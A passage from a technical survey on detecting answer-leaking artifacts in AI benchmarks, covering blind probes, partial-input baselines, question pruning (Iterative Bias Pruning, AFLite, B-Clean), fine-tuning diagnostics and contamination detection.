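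The same problem may affect the 51% that Chandak and colleagues report for MMMU-Pro. They combined two sets that present the benchmark's questions in ordinary form and as screenshots. If a random split put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half, the probe could have memorized the answer. Keeping both copies in the same half would show how much of the 51% comes from the style of the options.

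### Why a low score does not clear a test

A probe's accuracy is a lower bound on how predictable the answers are. A stronger model, more training questions or a different part of the input might reveal a pattern that the probe did not detect. The first version of Brown and colleagues' paper used MMMU's validation set, which has 900 questions in 30 subjects. A probe trained on four fifths of that set has only about 24 questions per subject, very few for learning a subject-specific pattern.

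More fundamentally, a probe cannot find a cue in the part of the input that designers withhold. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with altered versions of SNLI, the language inference dataset. One version contains three copies of every example, each with a different label and with that label in place of the premise. A model that reads only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels, but a model that also reads the premise can copy the answer from it.

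A probe that reads only the premise would detect this immediately, so they also encoded the label in a pair of code words, one added to the premise and the other to the hypothesis.

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise contains C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
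| Premise contains E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each word occurs once with every label, so one word alone doesn't help predict the answer. A model that sees both words can get every example right without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for artifacts of this kind in the real SNLI. A classifier that read only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling. This pattern is arguably as much a fact about photographs as an artifact, but the classifier still reached its answer using only one word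 of the premise.

TsT has the same limitation for images, because a text-only probe can't detect a cue in the picture, such as a racket that suggests "tennis". Designers could extend the probe as Feng and colleagues did, by adding back a little of the withheld information, such as the names of the objects in the picture. However many such probes they run, they could still miss a cue.

Using a probe to select questions has a related weakness. Feng and colleagues warn that it can produce questions just hard enough to fool the models used to select them. SWAG's designers chose the wrong options for this test of commonsense inference to defeat a set of partial-input classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that read the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

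### Different probes flag different questions

The gain describes a whole benchmark, but designers may also want to use s(x) to choose which questions to rewrite or remove. However, the ranking of questions depends on the probe. Brown and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.58 between the bias scores from two base models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

If the scores were jointly normal, a correlation of this size would mean that a little under 60% of the questions in one model's top 30% were also in the other's. Whether a question is flagged would therefore often depend on the choice of model. Averaging s(x) over several probes should make the list more stable. A single high score is better treated as a reason to examine a question than as proof that it is flawed.

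### A cue that exists need not be used

A successful probe shows that a model could have answered from the cue, but it doesn't show that any other model did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on SNLI. A RoBERTa model they trained on hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy, and another they trained on complete examples reached 91%. They then took 300 examples whose label a simpler model had predicted correctly and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypotheses and their telltale words unchanged.

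A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and fail. The full model got about 73% right on average. It scored only 42% when the rewriting turned a neutral pair into an entailment, but between 76% and 90% in the other five directions. It had learned to use the premise even though its training data often made that unnecessary.

Later results are mixed. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 language models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose reliance on the answer options, and found no such reliance when the models were also given the question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets than Srikanth and Rudinger did, and concludes that models trained on complete inputs sometimes rely on such cues, depending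 on the task and the data.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a language model, called a judge, reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step where the agent went wrong. One set contains 311 runs of an agent playing a text game. The designers inserted an error into each run, and their procedure left no written reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

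GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had not trained on this benchmark and scored only 58.8% and 57.2%, so they were evidently not using that rule. Xu and Gao confirmed this by adding plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which moved the cue but left the error in place. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0, but none of the models' 361 correct answers that had matched the old cue moved to the step the cue now indicated.

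The artifact barely affected models that had not trained on data containing it, but it was decisive for judges trained on the benchmark's own labels. Two small models, each trained twice on those labels, scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original runs, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. After the same change, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. A classifier with no information about where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the added text accounts for only a small part of these losses.

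The collapse in the trained judges' accuracy shows that they depended on the cue, even though at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new last step. Checking only whether the answers followed the cue would have missed this dependence.

Xu and Gao also recommend scoring a model on only the examples that a cue-only predictor gets wrong. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but they shared only 36. GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors that the classifier missed, so its score could not have come only from the cue the classifier used. The tie also depended on the mix of examples, since GPT-4.1 was 34.5 points ahead on naturally occurring failures and 17.6 points behind on failures that the designers had inserted. Designers can run these comparisons without collecting new labels.

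### Faults in the audit itself

An audit is also software, and its errors may look like findings. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented five kinds of fault in their own work. Their audit was of a different type: it edited benchmark questions and checked whether a model's score changed only when it should. They applied it to five safety benchmarks and two language models with about 7 billion parameters each.

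- Some edits never reached the model. One was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the change in every question of two benchmarks. A model would have looked perfectly stable because nothing had changed.
- A program that extracted answers from the models' free-form responses could read only 44% of them in one case and counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the style of a response could then change the score without changing the answer.
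- Some scoring rules did not match the benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, one model scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct one, so the score meant the opposite.
- The first method for calculating uncertainty treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the error margins unreliable.
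- The same number could mean opposite things. One model's answers on BBQ, another bias test, did not change at all when the edits changed the people described. That might mean that the model was fair or that the test was not working.

Li and colleagues introduced one of these errors while fixing another. Their new scoring program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words. If it found neither, it defaulted to the most common answer. Superficial edits then appeared to have exactly no effect, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they inspected the individual probabilities.

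None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. We therefore can't infer anything about the benchmarks from this result. The study is also a single case, so it does not show how common such faults are in other audits.

The random forest's 75.5% on CV-Bench is a similar case. Both the number and its explanation were plausible, and a reader could not tell from the number alone that some features depended on the answers. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a record of every fault they find, including what the wrong result looked like and how much the correction changed it.

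## How can one tell which failure lies behind a score?

A score depends on both the training data and the test questions, so a single score can't show which is at fault. Researchers can find out by changing either the training data or the test while keeping the other fixed. Tracking two scores, such as the score with the image and the blind score, also helps because a change may affect both or only one.

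### Adding challenge examples to the training data

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) investigates why models fail on challenge datasets, which are test sets designed to expose a weakness. A model might fail because its original training data contained nothing similar, because it can't learn the skill, or because the challenge dataset is itself flawed. To distinguish these causes, Liu and colleagues continued training a model on up to 1,000 challenge examples, then scored it again on both the original test and the challenge test.

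Most of their challenge datasets were altered versions of MultiNLI, the language inference dataset. One adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This doesn't change the meaning, but models often treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Another adds "and true is true" five times to the premise, to test whether long premises confuse a model. The table gives results for ESIM, a language inference model, and BiDAF, a reading comprehension model. Both are older than BERT, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers can use the method on any model they can train further.

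| Effect of the extra training | Example | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge score rises, original score holds | ESIM, "not" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between the two tests | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Neither score changes much | ESIM, long premises | A gap of about 2.5 points remained | The model has trouble learning the skill |
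| Original score falls | BiDAF, a misleading sentence added to each passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap, but the original score fell by 7% | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has an artifact |

The result for "not" points to a training failure. ESIM stopped treating the word as evidence after training on the 100 examples, which amount to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set. As with last-layer retraining, a small amount of suitable data repaired a model that had already learned most of what the task required. When neither score changes, the fault may lie in the model itself rather than in its training or evaluation.

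A fall in the original score is harder to interpret. On a challenge dataset about numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM but lowered its score on MultiNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of this dataset's 7,596 examples correctly without comparing any numbers:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
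2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

ESIM had probably learned rules like these, which don't work for ordinary sentences. So the dataset, which was designed to expose weaknesses in models, had an evaluation failure itself. The reading comprehension task has a similar flaw. Its misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence.

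The mix of labels in the extra examples can also lower the score on the original test. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables. They edited statements, often flipping the correct label between entailment and contradiction, and none of the edited statements were neutral. After training on 100 edited statements, the model's accuracy on flipped statements rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on the original test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. Accuracy on the unedited versions of the same statements fell by less than a point, so most of the loss was probably on neutral statements, perhaps because the extra training made the model less likely to choose that label.

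Even a large improvement on the challenge test may mean that the model has learned the dataset rather than the skill. In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues trained BERT on sentences that compare numbers, such as "more than 7 years", which implies "more than 2 years". After about 10,000 examples, BERT did well on new sentences of the same kind. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest a gap in the original training data. But when all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

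The same study found better generalization for a grammatical skill, recognizing that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". Training on some verbs carried over to others, but training on simple sentences was not enough for complex ones. Improvement after extra training is therefore better evidence of a training failure if it carries over to a second challenge dataset that was made differently from the first.

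### Training on the test's own patterns

Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B further on VSI-Train-10k, a set of 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. This raised the model's score by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it (its blind score). The higher blind score shows an evaluation failure, because the test must reward patterns that don't depend on the video.

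The result also points to a training failure. LLaVA-Video-7B had the videos during this training and could have learned to measure rooms and count chairs from them. If it had mainly learned to do that, its score with video would have risen while its blind score stayed near 26%. Instead, it learned a great deal that works without the video. This is more direct evidence than a text-only probe provides, because a probe is given only the text.

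The model may still use the video when it has one, despite the similar gains. It may have learned to answer questions both from the video and from typical answers, and the test can't distinguish the two methods when both give the right answer. Results on Brown and colleagues' reduced version of the test, which leaves out many predictable questions, suggest that this happened to some extent. On that version, the same training raised the score with video by 17.4 points and the blind score by 11.7, so the vision-blind gap grew by nearly six points, compared with 1.6 on the original test. The model had learned something about using video, but most of that improvement didn't show up on the flawed original.

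### Removing predictable questions

Changing the test while keeping the model fixed is the opposite experiment. Brown and colleagues propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which uses the bias scores s(x) that a blind probe assigns to questions held out of its training:

1. Calculate s(x) for every question still in the test.
2. Stop if no score is above a chosen threshold.
3. Remove a small batch of the questions with the highest scores.
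4. Repeat until the number of removed questions reaches a set limit.

The scores need recalculating after each removal because removing a question changes how common each answer is. Suppose a test has 100 counting questions, 50 with the answer "2", 30 with "3" and 20 with "4", and the probe gives the highest scores to questions with the most common answer. Always answering "2" scores 50%. If a designer removes 40 of the "2" questions at once, 30 of the remaining 60 questions have the answer "3", so always answering "3" scores 50%. Removing 40 questions one at a time, and recalculating after each, would leave 20 with each answer, so no fixed answer could score more than about 33%.

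Brown and colleagues' reduced test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, keeps 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. The next table gives LLaVA-Video-7B's scores after its extra training. The figures for the removed questions are calculated from the other two rows.

| Questions | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| 2,362 kept | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 points |
| 2,768 removed | 64.3% | 55.5% | 8.8 points |

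As a control, they removed the same number of questions at random, ten times. The gap averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the rise to 16.7 did not come from having a smaller test. But on the questions that pruning removed, the model still did almost nine points better with the video, so pruning also discarded some evidence of visual ability.

The first version of the paper presented VSI-Bench-Debiased as a product of the automated procedure, but according to the revision, Brown and colleagues built it with hand-written filters. Automated pruning of about the same number of questions produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points, depending on how many questions of each type it removed. Random removal produced gaps of 12.2 to 12.4 points. The improvement from automated pruning was roughly half that from the hand-written filters.

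A milder automated run removed 1,000 questions and left the gap at 12.4 points, even though the average bias score fell steadily. Lower bias scores therefore do not guarantee that a test depends more on the video. Designers need to check a pruned test with a model other than the one that selected the questions.

The remaining questions also cover a different mix of skills. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. A change in the overall score may partly reflect this new mix, so comparing scores within each question type is safer.

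The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. When a language model selected 200 questions for removal and a random forest selected 1,000, only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

### Which models the pruning affects

Brown and colleagues compared seven models on the original and reduced tests. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S and 4.3 points for LLaVA-Video-7B with its extra training. These two models also had the highest blind scores on the original test, 46.9% and 44.7%. For the other five, whose blind scores were between 25.9% and 32.5%, the change in the gap ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points.

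One would expect this if the pruning weakened a shortcut that only some of the models had learned. A wider gap is evidence of both faults, because the original test rewarded the shortcut and the model had learned it. An unchanged gap doesn't show that the original test was sound, since the model may not have learned the shortcut. If Brown and colleagues had checked only LLaVA-Video-7B without its extra training, they would have seen an improvement of just half a point.

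They also tried pruning on MMMU, where training a blind probe on the test questions had produced no gain. They removed the 100 of 900 questions on which tuning had raised the bias score most. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, compared with an average of 6.7 (standard deviation 0.6) after random removal. This is within the range of random removal, as expected if there was no learnable pattern to remove. The model's blind score fell only from 42.8% to 40.4%, so the remaining questions were still largely answerable from general knowledge.

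### Other ways to filter a dataset

AFLite, an older method, also removes examples that are easy to predict. It trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the examples they most often get right when those examples are held out, and repeats the process on the rest. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a test of commonsense reasoning, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tried it on several other datasets.

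On SNLI, AFLite reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, because RoBERTa still reached 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. Repeating the selection also mattered, since removing the same number of examples in one pass reduced accuracy only to 72.1%.

However, AFLite filtered the training and test data together, so one can't tell from the 30-point drop which was at fault. Its classifiers also used features of the premise and hypothesis together, not just part of the input, so they could remove easy examples that contained no artifact. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

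Another experiment by Le Bras and colleagues does isolate the effect of the training data. They trained RoBERTa on about a third of SNLI, selected by AFLite, and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to expose models that rely on superficial features of words and grammar. Accuracy on one part of HANS was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size. Since the test stayed the same, the difference is good evidence that the full SNLI training set had encouraged shortcuts.

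MMStar and MMMU-Pro filtered only the test, removing questions that existing models could answer without the image. This does not remove patterns that a model could learn later, and both benchmarks can still be partly answered without images.

A filter's success also depends on how it measures predictability. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) tried three filters on MM-AU, a dataset of questions about traffic videos. The first filter did not produce a test at any threshold on which the models did better with the video than without it. The second did, but it left very few questions. Only the third produced such a test while keeping a usable number of questions and bringing the models' scores without the video closer to chance.

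### B-Clean and lucky guesses

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter that tailors a benchmark to the group of models being compared. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that any model got right, and the researchers compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They used it with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three benchmarks, and it removed about three quarters of the questions from each.

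This looks like evidence that most of the questions are flawed, but the rule also removes many questions by luck. If M models guess at random among N options, the chance that at least one gets a question right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

*DatBench* (2026), a collection of filtered vision benchmarks, uses this formula to warn about such counts. Removing every question that at least one of three random guessers answers correctly would eliminate about 58% (1 − 0.75³) of a flawless four-option test.

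| Benchmark | Options | Questions kept | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from three random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

The models answered far more questions correctly than random guessing would, so luck doesn't fully explain their scores. But luck could still account for many of the questions B-Clean removes from MMMU-Pro. Suppose all three models could answer the same 30% of the questions without images and guessed at random on the rest. Each would have a blind score of 47.5%, close to the actual scores of 45–50%. B-Clean would remove those 30% and another 40% that at least one model guessed correctly (0.7 × 57.8%). More than half of the removed questions would then be sound.

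Another problem is that removing every question that any of the three models got right blind may do little to separate flawed questions from sound ones. If some MicroVQA questions gave away their answers and others did not, the models should tend to succeed on the same ones. Their blind scores were 43.8%, 44.9% and 32.1%. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have failed on 0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679, or 21%, of the questions. They actually failed on 23%, only slightly more. The models may have been able to rule out a few options on most questions without knowing many answers outright.

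The next table shows each model's score with images before and after the cleaning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues note that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, and they take this as a sign that answers found without images had partly inflated the original rankings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both benchmarks, but the new leads are only 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro (about 5 questions) and 2.0 points on MedXpertQA-MM (about 10). Leads this small could easily be chance. The change on MMMU-Pro is still notable because GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points before the cleaning.

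GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The cleaning can cause this even if the images didn't mislead the model. B-Clean keeps only questions that a model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and always repeated its blind answers would score zero, however well it had scored before the cleaning. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't part of the cleaning.

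Lucky guesses remove more questions as more models are added. With 27 random guessers, the rule would remove 99.96% of a four-option test. *DatBench* uses 27 models, so it removes open-ended questions after a single correct answer but sets a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) removes any question that one of its models answers correctly from a blank image, much as B-Clean does. It avoids most lucky guesses by first excluding yes/no and either-or questions.

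Another solution is to repeat the blind test. In the blind control of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, B-Clean's rule would remove the 67 tasks that the model solved at least once, while a rule requiring three correct answers would remove only 4. The stricter rule would miss some questions where a model can narrow down the options but can't settle on one.

Asadi and colleagues describe an optional step that they did not use for these results. The step is to train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any other questions it can answer. This could catch patterns that the original models had not learned, but it would also add a fourth model that can guess correctly by chance, which would raise the expected share of questions removed from a flawless four-option test to 68%.

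### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks start with the test, because designers can do the first two before they know which models people will use it for.

| Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Ask the strongest available model every question several times without the image | A score reliably above guessing means that the test has an evaluation failure. A low score leaves the matter open. |
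| Train a text-only probe on some test questions and score it on the rest | A gain means that the test contains patterns a model could learn. No gain means only that this probe found none. |
| Give one trained model ordinary questions and questions on which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer | A drop, with errors that match the cue, suggests a training failure. |
| Add counterexamples to the training data and keep the tests fixed | An improvement that carries over to a differently made test means that the original training data was at fault. |
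| Remove predictable questions, keep the model fixed, and compare with random removal | A vision-blind gap that widens more than with random removal means that the test rewarded a shortcut this model had learned. |

If a test passes the first two checks but the model fails the third, the test has exposed a training failure. If the test fails the first two checks but the model passes the third, the flaw in the test may not have affected this model's score, although it could inflate the next model's. When both the test and the model fail, designers should repair the test first, so that they can use it to tell whether new training data has helped.

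The last two checks need a measure that played no part in choosing the examples. If a designer uses a probe to prune a test, that probe is almost guaranteed to do worse on the pruned test. The gap for a separate model is more informative.

### Cases the procedure cannot settle

It is hard to tell which failure lies behind a score when the same program generated both the training and the test questions. Training may teach a model the skill, the program's patterns, or both, and every test from that program contains the same patterns. Pruning the test helps only in part, since the extra training raised LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score even on the pruned VSI-Bench-Debiased. Questions from a different source would be a better test, but a lower score on them could also mean that they are harder or that their format is unfamiliar.

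The effects of pretrained knowledge are difficult to trace because researchers usually can't remove a fact, such as the normal height of a refrigerator, from a model's training data and retrain it. Altered images can show whether the model relies on the fact, but not which training examples caused it to do so. Pruning a benchmark with a small probe also won't remove questions that only a larger model has enough pretrained knowledge to answer.

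Contamination can look like either failure. A model that remembers leaked answers has a high blind score, even if the questions contain no pattern that another model could learn. A probe trained on other test questions will not detect this, because remembering the answer to one question doesn't help answer another. Separate methods are used to check for signs that a model has seen a test, but a negative result may mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the method was too weak (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*).

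They give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share that such an audit is likely to detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m).

Here m is the number of questions checked, and e is the difference between the average scores of leaked and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The constant gives an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If e is 0.5, an audit of 900 questions is likely to detect a leak only if it affects at least about 17% of them. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable for small numbers of questions. Estimating e also requires two comparable sets of questions, one known to be in the model's training data and one known not to be. Outside researchers often have no such sets for commercial models whose training data is secret.
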